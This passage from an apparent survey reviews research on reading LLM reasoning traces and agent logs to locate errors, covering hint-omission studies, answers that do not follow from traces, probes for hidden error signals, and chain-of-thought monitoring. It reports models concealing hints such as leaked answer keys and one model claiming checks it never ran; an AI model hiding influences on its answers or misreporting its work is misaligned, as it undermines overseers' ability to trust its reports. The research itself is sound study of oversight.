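Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested the other ability. They used traces from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, on 15 GSM8K problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the sentence again. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the new version had a different meaning. A language model compared the two versions, and the researchers used only clear cases.

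The researchers turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of what the model wrote when that sentence was missing.

In one question, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 meters. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

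| Option | Earlier sentence | What the model writes without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | Much the same target sentence |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters | Much the same target sentence |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | "So first, maybe I should find ..." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | Much the same target sentence |

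The right answer is C, which contains no information about James or his sprints. When C is missing, the model starts looking for a plan instead of listing the facts. B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that contains the number 60, but that number is also in the question, so the model can still find it when B is missing.

The 80 participants, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

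The participants often agreed with one another, so they weren't simply guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (42% in the paper's abstract). They scored 37.8% on traces by DeepSeek-R1 and a below-chance 20.9% on traces by Qwen3. Their expectations about how reasoning works seem to have misled them on the Qwen3 questions.

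Those expectations helped participants answer correctly when the influential sentence supplied a result. In a problem about a dance class, most correctly chose "That leaves 20 − 4 = 16 students remaining" as the sentence that influenced "Let me calculate 25% of 16". Without the earlier sentence, the model stopped to check where the 16 came from.

### Whether deletion measures reliance

The main objection to this experiment is that its definition of influence differs from what most people mean by relying on a step. In the sprint question, the model may well have used option B even though it didn't need it. A reader who chose B could be right about the original run and still get no credit.

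The test may also make small influences look large. Levy and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, so that chance couldn't change the result. But when two continuations are almost equally likely, removing a phrase that hardly matters can switch the model from one to the other. This might explain the result for a question about the price of 16 glasses, in which the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the influence is "Okay, let's see", the first sentence of the trace. Without that opening, the model went on to state the total instead of checking it. Repeated sampling with and without the opening would show whether it made a check much more likely or only slightly so.

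Changing the next sentence also doesn't necessarily change the answer. The model will probably reach 540 meters whether it starts by listing the facts about James or by making a plan. A step's advantage, by contrast, measures its effect on the final outcome. Readers might do better if asked which step the answer depended on, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

These objections weaken Levy and colleagues' broader conclusion that models use language under very different rules from people. To support it, they would need to run the same test on reasoning written by people, because it may be just as hard to predict which sentence in a student's notes, if deleted, would have changed the next one. The narrower conclusion holds up better. Readers formed confident and widely shared beliefs about how one sentence led to another, and most of those beliefs were wrong when the researchers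 tested them by deletion.

### Why readers can do one and not the other

The results of the two experiments are compatible because the tasks require different information. A reader can check 96 − 15 = 71 with only the question and some arithmetic, since the step is false whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. Someone has to change the step and run the model again to find out whether the model relied on it.

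The students who were good at finding planted errors showed signs of the same difficulty when Lim and colleagues asked them, on a different problem, which step led most directly to the final answer. They agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30 for plain traces and ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats), even though the traces had few steps to choose from. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, since the step that leads "most directly" to an answer could be the last calculation or the main idea. Even so, students who chose different steps can't all have identified the one that mattered most.

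The students also tended to assume that an error affected the answer. When they picked a step in a faulty trace, they had to say whether the error changed the final answer, and they said yes in 148 of 153 cases. They had picked the wrong step in 44 of the 153, so in at least 39 cases they said yes without having found the actual error. Yes is often a good guess for a short solution with a planted error, but a reader who always says yes would be wrong about Trace B, where the error is harmless.

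Neither experiment tested whether readers can find the error that caused a real failure. The models studied by Levy and colleagues solved every problem, so there were no failures to explain. In the other experiment, the researchers inserted the errors into correct solutions, so GPT-5 had not made them.

### Which traces people find understandable

People may also feel that they understand a trace when it tells them little about the model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, ran four studies with 25 people each. Participants read five questions about events that happened at the same time, together with the model's answer and some reasoning, and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. Each group saw only one kind of text:

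- DeepSeek-R1's own trace
- a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer
- a correct derivation that a program had assembled from the facts

| Statement or question | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning agrees with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
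| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

R1's raw traces scored lowest on every measure of understanding. But when the researchers trained four small models on each kind of text, the traces gave the highest accuracy for three of them, and the program's derivations did worse than the summaries and explanations. Text can therefore be useful for training a model even if people don't find it clear.

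Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's derivations scored highest here too, at 4.86, although the program built them from the facts without looking inside any model. Participants had no way to know this, because the instructions described all the texts as explanations of how the model arrived at its answer. Their ratings therefore measure how clear an explanation seems. Bhambri and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could find an error or predict what the model would do, so a high rating may only reflect a short and tidy argument.

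Many people never see a raw trace. *When the Chain Breaks* reports that, as of March 2026, the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries of the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. Summaries are probably easier to read, but readers can't find a false step that a summary leaves out.

### Interactive tools

If long traces are hard to read, a better display might help. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested a display that divides a solution into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Readers can click on a statement to highlight what it depends on. They can also correct a step and have the model continue from there.

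In the experiment, 37 people used this display and 43 read ordinary traces. Each person judged four of Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to GSM8K problems, two of them correct and two with errors the model had made itself.

| Measure | Interactive display | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
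| People who recognized at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong answers corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the interactive display significantly easier and more useful, but they were no better at judging the solutions with it. They did somewhat worse, though Schröppel found no significant difference in how well they judged or corrected the solutions. The structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, which may be one reason people did no better. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

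Tests with planted errors may overstate how well readers can spot mistakes in ordinary traces. People given ordinary traces judged only 68% of solutions correctly, and accepting every solution would have scored 50%. Nearly half of them recognized neither of the two mistakes, even though these were grade-school problems and the best performers could earn a bonus. In the other study, students caught 22 of 24 planted errors in plain traces. The two groups differed in many ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to real errors being harder to catch. But a strong model's errors on easy problems are likely to look plausible, and a reader may make the same mistakes.

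*When the Chain Breaks* describes a more elaborate tool, ReasonDiag, for traces with dozens or hundreds of steps. The tool checks factual claims against the web and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It then marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from them to the later steps they may have affected.

ReasonDiag tested its detector on 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. The detector found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right, which gave it a better F1 score (0.47 against 0.39). ReasonDiag allows more false alarms because it is designed for people to review its flags, so its usefulness depends on how well they can reject the false ones.

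In *When the Chain Breaks*, sixteen people from a university used the tool on two traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The study had no comparison group and didn't score accuracy, so the rating shows only that they liked the tool, not how much they could tell from a trace. People also liked the interactive display that didn't improve their judgments.

One participant, a mathematics student, used ReasonDiag to diagnose a wrong answer in a 97-step calculation. She clicked on the answer, followed the red line back, and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Her account of where the argument went wrong is convincing, but the red line shows only how the argument appears to depend on the error, because a language model drew the connections between steps by reading the text. To confirm that the borrowing error caused the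 wrong answer, someone would still have to correct that digit and let the model continue.

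## Failures whose cause is not written in the trace

Correcting a marked step and letting the model continue can confirm a cause only if the cause is written in the trace, and sometimes it isn't. The model may use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Its answer may not follow from its steps, as in Trace C, where the steps reach nine bags and the model answers 8. The model may also settle on an answer early and write the supporting steps afterward.

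### Hints that the trace leaves out

To show that a trace omits a cause, researchers have to know the cause, so they plant one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased prompts for BBH tasks, for example with worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or with an answer from a supposed expert. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that these features regularly swayed the models' answers without appearing in the traces.

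Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often traces omit a cause of the model's answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint influenced the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

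Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The procedure was:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, the hint counts as an influence.
4. A judge decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

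Step 4 used two judging methods. One was Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was a keyword search followed by a panel of three models for the traces where the search found nothing.

| What the hint tells the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's verdicts | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
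| A tag in the question gives this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All of these** | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The sixth kind of hint only moved the wrong option to position A, so it added no text that a trace could mention. Judged by Claude, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and parameter count was a weak predictor of the rate.

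DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the studies. The measured rate of omission therefore depends on the hints and the judge as much as on the model.

The professor hint shows how much the result depends on the judge. The keyword search accepted any trace with a phrase like "the expert believes", while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the same option from chemistry passes the keyword search but may fail Claude's test. Even a bare mention would help someone explain a failure, because it suggests what to remove from the prompt before trying again.

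In some cases that look like omissions, the hint may not have influenced the answer, so the trace left nothing out. The experiment compares one run without the hint to one run with it, and a small change to a prompt can change an answer for unrelated reasons. Some of those changes will produce the hinted answer by chance.

Still, the hints all pointed to wrong options, so when the model had answered correctly without the hint, the hint probably caused the failure. If the trace doesn't mention the professor's hint, a rater will mark the first false claim about chemistry. The wrong answer may depend on that claim, but the model might never have written it without the hint.

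When a trace omits something that influenced the answer, the reader may also find no error to mark. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the right answer, presented as a user's guess. They collected 180 cases, 30 from each model, in which the guess changed the model's answer from wrong to right. One of the researchers read the traces. The paper's percentages work out to 173 traces that never mentioned the guess, 87 of which contained a logically valid solution.

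These are successes, so there is no failure to explain. The valid solutions may not be made up, because the guess could have led the model to try a method that it then carried out as written. But a reader of those 87 traces could not tell that the same model had failed the same question without help.

### Answers that don't follow from the trace

Even when no experimenter has planted the cause of a failure, a reader can still check whether the written steps lead to the answer. Dai and Fan (2026) did this for a simple counting task in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They asked 205 models to count a row of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas. Each model was nearly always right up to some length, then stopped counting correctly within a narrow range of lengths. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

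Dai and Fan retrieved stored traces and classified all 697 from failed counts. With help from a language model, they applied a fixed rubric covering the strategy in the trace, the way it failed, and whether the returned number could have come from the visible reasoning. In 434 traces (62%), the number could not have come from that reasoning. Some of these traces described a method but contained no arithmetic, and some contradicted the answer. Others confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting, or broke off before the end.

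| How the trace failed | Traces |
|---|---|
| Names a number first, then "checks" that agree with it | 57 |
| Describes counting without doing any | 47 |
| Counts an inaccurate copy of the row | 26 |
| Writes a numbered list that runs past the true end | 96 |
| Writes a list that stops at a round number | 125 |
| Counts in groups and gets the size of the last one wrong | 95 |
| Uses a valid formula with a number it never measured | 56 |
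| Repeats its checks until the token limit | 140 |
| Reaches a number that never gets into the reply | 55 |

One model, given 37 items, wrote that multiple checks had confirmed its count of 36, but its trace shows no counting. This is a clearer example than Trace C, which does contain steps that lead to a conclusion.

The figure of 434 may include traces that are incomplete simply because they broke off. The last two rows of the table contain 195 traces that never gave a number properly. Even if all 195 are among the 434, 239 traces with other faults remain, a third of the failures.

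Correct answers can also lack a derivation. Dai and Fan found 80 correct answers at lengths beyond the model's usual limit, and 30 of them came with no actual count. One model gave up its tally at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was the correct number.

The 125 lists that stop at a round number are a less obvious case. A reader can see that a list is too short or too long, but nothing in the trace explains why the model stopped at 100 and not at 87.

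Counting identical items is an unusual task, so the 62% probably doesn't apply to algebra or physics. In most tasks, a model can write down a partial result and tie it to a place in the problem, but in a row of identical letters, it can write "40 so far" and still be unable to find the fortieth letter again. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the counting limit was zero.

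Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, checked about 65,000 traces on more typical material, from six models answering multiple-choice questions about history, politics and general facts in six languages. They removed the final answer from each trace, translated the rest into English if necessary, and had Llama 4 Scout choose the option that the reasoning supported. They counted a mismatch when its choice differed from the model's own answer. Given the steps of Trace C, the judge would choose nine bags, which differs from the model's answer of 8.

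The table shows the share of traces with a mismatch. English and Spanish use the Latin script, and Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean don't.

| Model | Latin script | Other scripts | Wrong answers in English | Wrong answers in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.3% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5% | 7.2% | 10.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.2% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 1.3% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 18.0% |
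| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.3% | 6.2% | 11.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.8% | 7.4% | 12.9% | 28.1% |

Mismatches were at least twice as common in non-Latin scripts as in Latin script for five of the models, and 1.9 times as common for Qwen2.5 72B. The script itself may not be the reason, since Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, had rates close to those for Spanish in five of the six models. Korean had by far the highest rates, and without it the ratio would be between 1.6 and 2.2. Translation could also contribute, because a mistranslated step can break a sound argument.

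The judge, Llama 4 Scout, is another source of uncertainty. Two people who did the same task chose the same option 80% of the time (a kappa of 0.7). On 24 cases where they agreed, the judge matched them on only 15. It may also have been able to answer many of the questions itself. If it sometimes chose its own answer and ignored the trace, it would report false mismatches mainly where the model had answered wrongly, which is where the reported mismatch rates are highest.

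Taken at face value, the rates mean that at least 72% of the wrong answers, in each of these languages and models, came with reasoning that supported them. So on questions like these, a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer explains only a minority of failures. In the other cases, we still don't know whether the model reached the wrong answer through the argument it wrote.

### Answers that form before the trace reaches them

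In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when an answer forms inside a model with when it appears in the text. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks.

At the end of each step, they took the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They converted it into probabilities for the next token using the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer, a technique called the logit lens. If the right answer had a probability above 0.3, the model counted as committed to it. Separately, a program checked whether the right answer had appeared in the text so far. The result for a trace is the share of steps on which the two checks agree. Here is an invented example:

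| Step | Probability of the right answer | Committed? | In the text? | Do the checks agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The checks agree on two of four steps, or 50%. In the study, agreement averaged 61.9% and ranged from 4% to 92% across pairs of models and benchmarks.

Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In the most common type, which covered 58.0% of mismatches, the measured probability hardly changed during the step, as if the model had finished but kept writing. Replacing these steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged. Cutting the trace off at one of them gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Some of that gain might be because these steps come later in the trace, so the cut removes less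 of the reasoning.

This is good evidence that traces often continue after the work is done, but much weaker evidence about failures, because the measure tracks the probability of the *right* answer. Suppose a model reaches the answer of 7 bags immediately and then writes Trace A to fit. The right answer never becomes likely and never appears as a result, so the two checks can agree at every step and give the trace a perfect score. The measure can also miss answers that span several tokens. A simple text search for the right answer can produce a false match, because the phrase "bags of 9" in the pen problem contains it before any calculation.

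In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, which suits the study of failures better. They compared three ways of predicting the final option partway through a trace, using two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. In the first, a small classifier read the model's internal activations. In the second, they interrupted the model and forced it to answer. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and either named the option the text indicated or reported that it didn't indicate one yet.

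On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while Gemini needed much more of the trace. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The difference between the classifier's and Gemini's rates of improvement is near zero when the text keeps pace with the internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between benchmarks was smaller, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

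An early answer doesn't prove that the later steps have no effect, though. *Drop the Act* (2026) also uses forced answers, and points out that they detect when a correct answer becomes available, not whether the visible reasoning caused it. Models also revise their answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model solving a problem about a dragon first answers 1,200, then identifies a missing subtraction and corrects the answer to 200.

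Resampling experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that models usually don't commit early to wrong answers in math, since at most about one in eight of those answers was likely from the first step onward. Early commitment may be typical on recall questions. If a model misremembers a date and then writes three paragraphs of historical argument, the error lies in its recall of the date rather than in the argument.

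### Signs of error inside the network

If the cause of a failure isn't in the text, it may be possible to find some sign of it in the network. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for one with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state. Let **h** be the hidden state at the last token of a trace. The probe estimates

p(error) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

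where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on 100 math problems sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that traces with wrong answers get high scores.

AUROC measures the probe's success as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen2.5 3B, the probe reached about 0.95 on 200 new problems. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in the text.

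That conclusion goes well beyond the result, because the probe may only have learned to recognize hard problems. A hard problem affects the hidden state and also makes a wrong answer more likely, whether or not the model detects an error. The researchers controlled for this by comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem. The last column of the table converts their results to an approximate AUROC, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

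| Model | AUROC on new problems | Problems with right and wrong traces | Difference in score on those problems (Cohen's *d*) | Approximate AUROC on those problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.956 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.737 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.811 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.852 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The figure falls from 0.95 to roughly 0.65 when the problem is held fixed. For the DeepSeek model, the wrong traces scored slightly lower than the right ones, though this could easily be chance. The scores for the other three models probably contain some signal about the individual trace, but it is far weaker than the headline figure suggests.

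The claim that the text conceals the signal is also uncertain. After the first step of a trace, the probe reached 0.79, while a classifier given the text of that step reached 0.59. But the classifier used only word frequencies. The comparison doesn't test a competent reader who sees the question and could also guess that it was hard.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve answers. They generated 12 attempts at each problem with Qwen2.5 3B and kept the one with the lowest error score, which gave the right answer 62% of the time. Choosing the most common answer gave 75%. One would expect this from a probe that mainly recognizes hard problems, since all 12 attempts are at the same problem. In most settings, removing the probe's "error direction" from the hidden states changed accuracy by at most a few points. Mixing the hidden states equally with those from a correct trace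 reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

The failed repairs only weakly support the inference that the signal is a readout of the computation with no causal role, because such crude interventions would probably make the model produce nonsense whatever the signal's role. The more cautious conclusion is that nobody has yet fixed an error this way.

The counting experiments show more directly that a network can contain information without using it where a probe finds it. In six open models, Dai and Fan could read the running count from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Editing the part of that state that encoded the count almost never changed the answer, but shifting the count at every item in the row, in the middle layers, changed the answer in three of the six models.

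Even a perfect probe of this kind would have limited use for explaining a failure. It returns one number for the whole trace, which can indicate that the answer is probably wrong but doesn't identify a faulty step or a reason.

### Traces that readers see only in summary

A cause may also be in the trace but missing from the text the reader sees. Several developers' chat interfaces showed only summaries of the reasoning, and programmers who use a provider's API can face the same limit. Dai and Fan got no reasoning text for five of the 122 reasoning setups they tested, and some providers gave them a paraphrase of a hidden trace.

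A rater who marks the first error in a summary may be marking the wrong place. A summary can also make a sound trace look like a mismatch. If a model counted carefully but the paraphrase says only that it "checked the total", a reader can't derive the answer from the visible text. Some of the 434 underivable counts may have arisen this way. Researchers also can't sample new continuations from a given step without the exact text that the model wrote.

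Using a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw traces but in only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero, so someone who read only its replies would have concluded that it never mentions a hint. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but it may be missing because a reply is usually much shorter than a trace and leaves out most of the trace's content.

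### When the model needs its trace

The main reply to these results is *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025). When a model has to write down intermediate results to use them, a reader can see them too. Hints in multiple-choice questions are close to the opposite case, because a model can copy the hinted letter without any reasoning.

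The contrast between MMLU and GPQA Diamond supports this reply, and Dai and Fan provide a more direct test. They gave Gemma 4 26B a written history of objects swapping places and asked where the objects ended up. Then they replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a different history. When the model answered immediately, its answers moved toward the other history on 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a dummy edit. When it could reason first, it went back over the written history, and the trace undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases. The written steps determined the answer despite the edit. They ran this test on only one model, but traces helped others with the same task. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models tracked longer histories, and the median improvement among the 13 was a factor of 4.6.

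Li and colleagues report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Across 35 pairs of models and benchmarks, the text and the internal state agreed less in the settings where writing a trace improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). The pattern depends heavily on one benchmark of planning puzzles, and a rank correlation was weaker and could be due to chance. The two findings are also compatible, because a model might need its first five steps to find the answer and then write ten more. Those extra steps would make the timing look poor even though the model needed the earlier ones.

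The reply has limits. People can't always follow a trace that the model needs, as with the models trained on partly shuffled traces. Such a trace can also leave out some of what influenced the answer. For example, a model may need several lines of physics to narrow four options to two, then choose between them because of what the professor believes.

The lines of physics still have value despite the omission. Young cites Baker and colleagues for a similar point, that traces can be very informative for monitoring even when they don't fully reflect the internal computation. In the earlier example where a remark in the prompt suggested the answer 7, a rater would still be right to mark the subtraction in Trace A. Rerunning the problem without the remark would test its influence. If the model then writes 81 in most attempts, the remark probably caused the failure. In an ordinary failure, though,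 nobody knows in advance which part of the prompt to remove.

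## Finding the decisive error in an agent's long run

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a database, and reading the results. The record of its run contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, which are known as observations. The record may have more than a hundred steps, which makes the decisive error harder to find, but readers can also use the observations as evidence that the model didn't write itself.

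### What the record of a run adds

Observations let a reader check claims directly. If an agent writes that its code passes every test, but the test output one step earlier lists two failures, the claim is false. Sometimes the reader has to look outside the record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs. When an agent had failed to find something online, the annotators had to visit the websites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

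Agents also have many chances to repair their mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, almost eight per run. Excluding the one decisive error in each run, the agent later repaired 62% of these errors, while 31% persisted to the end. The other 7% remained but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the count. These shares are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what happened to an error (kappa = 0.38).

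A run can also fail when the model has made no mistake. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) includes rate limits, missing API keys and wrong tool descriptions in its list of error types. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, a 2026 paper on locating decisive errors, excludes runs that failed only because of an API timeout, since the cause was obvious and wasn't the agent's fault. Excluding these runs is reasonable for a test of diagnosis, but it would distort an estimate of how often agents cause their own failures.

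The scoring can be wrong too. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 60 runs recorded as failures and found that six had given a correct or equivalent answer.

### Three different steps in one failed run

Qi and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3-Max acts as an airline's customer service agent. A customer wants to postpone her outbound and return flights by one day each and take a direct flight out. She also asks about upgrading to business class within a budget of $200. The airline requires all flights in a reservation to be in the same cabin class. The run has 49 steps, numbered from 0.

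| Step | What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Searches for flights without applying the customer's time limits | It still finds a suitable flight |
| 13 | Leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations | Later estimates are wrong too, but the task is still possible |
| 25 | Offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, for $152 | The plan breaks the cabin rule |
| 27 | Submits the upgrade | The system charges both flights as business class, and the $725 total exceeds the gift card's balance |
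| 31–43 | Tries other ways to pay | The payments keep failing |
| 45 | Hands the customer over to a person | The run counts as a failure |

The first error, at step 9, does no lasting harm. The problem becomes visible at step 27, when the payment fails. The annotators placed the decisive error at step 25, where the agent committed to an upgrade that the airline doesn't allow.

A reader who starts from the symptom might conclude that the agent can't handle payments. The agent made the same misdiagnosis and spent most of the remaining steps on payment methods. The error at step 25 is also easy to miss because the arithmetic is correct and the price is within the budget. A reader has to remember a rule from the beginning of the record to see it.

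### Defining the decisive error

Zhang and colleagues give a formal definition of a decisive error. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and call the new run τ′. The error is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

The difficulty is what happens after step *t*. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions are corrected too, and Qi and colleagues likewise let the rest of the run "unfold correctly". Taken literally, this would make the harmless search at step 9 decisive, because the run would have succeeded if the agent had searched properly and then made no further mistakes. Correcting the harmless product in Trace D raised the same difficulty.

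Qi and colleagues avoid this in practice by telling annotators to ignore errors that the agent fixed or that didn't affect the outcome. A better definition would let the same agent continue, mistakes included, as in the rollouts from shorter traces.

### Agreement about the decisive step

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts divided the failures among themselves and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. They then checked one another's work. The labeling took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure. Each failure initially had only one reader, so the final labels can't be used to measure how often independent readers would choose the same step.

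Qi and colleagues had three people label each run separately and used the step that at least two of them chose.

| | Customer service (τ²-Bench) | Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 29.3 | 119.7 |
| Runs in the benchmark | 400 | 86 |
| Pairs of raters who chose the same step | 91.2% | 66.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa (for three or more raters) | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The kappa of 0.91 applies only to the customer service runs. For coding, the researchers started with 110 runs and dropped the 24 in which all three raters chose different steps. In every remaining run, at least one of the three pairs of raters agreed, so pairwise agreement couldn't have been below 33%. Including the 24 dropped runs would lower pairwise agreement from 66.7% to about 52%. Kappa would fall to a similar level, because raters choosing among more than a hundred steps rarely agree by chance.

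The raters also saw labels suggested by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which could have drawn them toward the same step. On the customer service runs, Gemini's suggestion matched the final label 76.8% of the time. No single model determined the labels, but the agreement figure of 0.91 may still overstate how well people would agree without suggestions.

### Agreement about the kind of error

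Zhou and colleagues asked raters which of 17 kinds of error a run contained, such as faulty reasoning, a failed tool call or a repetitive cycle. The raters didn't have to identify the decisive step. The researchers sampled 60 runs and kept 42. They removed six with acceptable answers, three with mismatched or incomplete tasks, and nine whose outcomes they couldn't resolve.

Two people separately labeled the remaining 42 runs for 17 kinds of error, each making 714 yes-or-no decisions. They agreed on 86.8% of these, but kappa was only 0.472. Most runs contain few of the 17 kinds of error, so the raters would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The published figures imply that both marked an error in about 57 decisions, only one did in 94, and neither did in 563. When at least one of them marked an error, both did in only about 38% of cases.

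GPT-5.6 Sol, which labeled 2,857 failed attempts for the main study, agreed with the two people 88.0% of the time on average (91.5% with one and 84.5% with the other), with a kappa of 0.538. This is about as well as the two people agreed with each other, which is a modest standard. The labels can't establish what caused a failure, because an error counts even if the agent later recovers from it.

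*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed when labeling failures. They labeled 1,821 runs from six kinds of task, including text games, household chores and travel planning. For each failure, they marked a range of steps, named the kind of failure and labeled it "core" if it directly caused the run to fail or prevented a significant gain in score.

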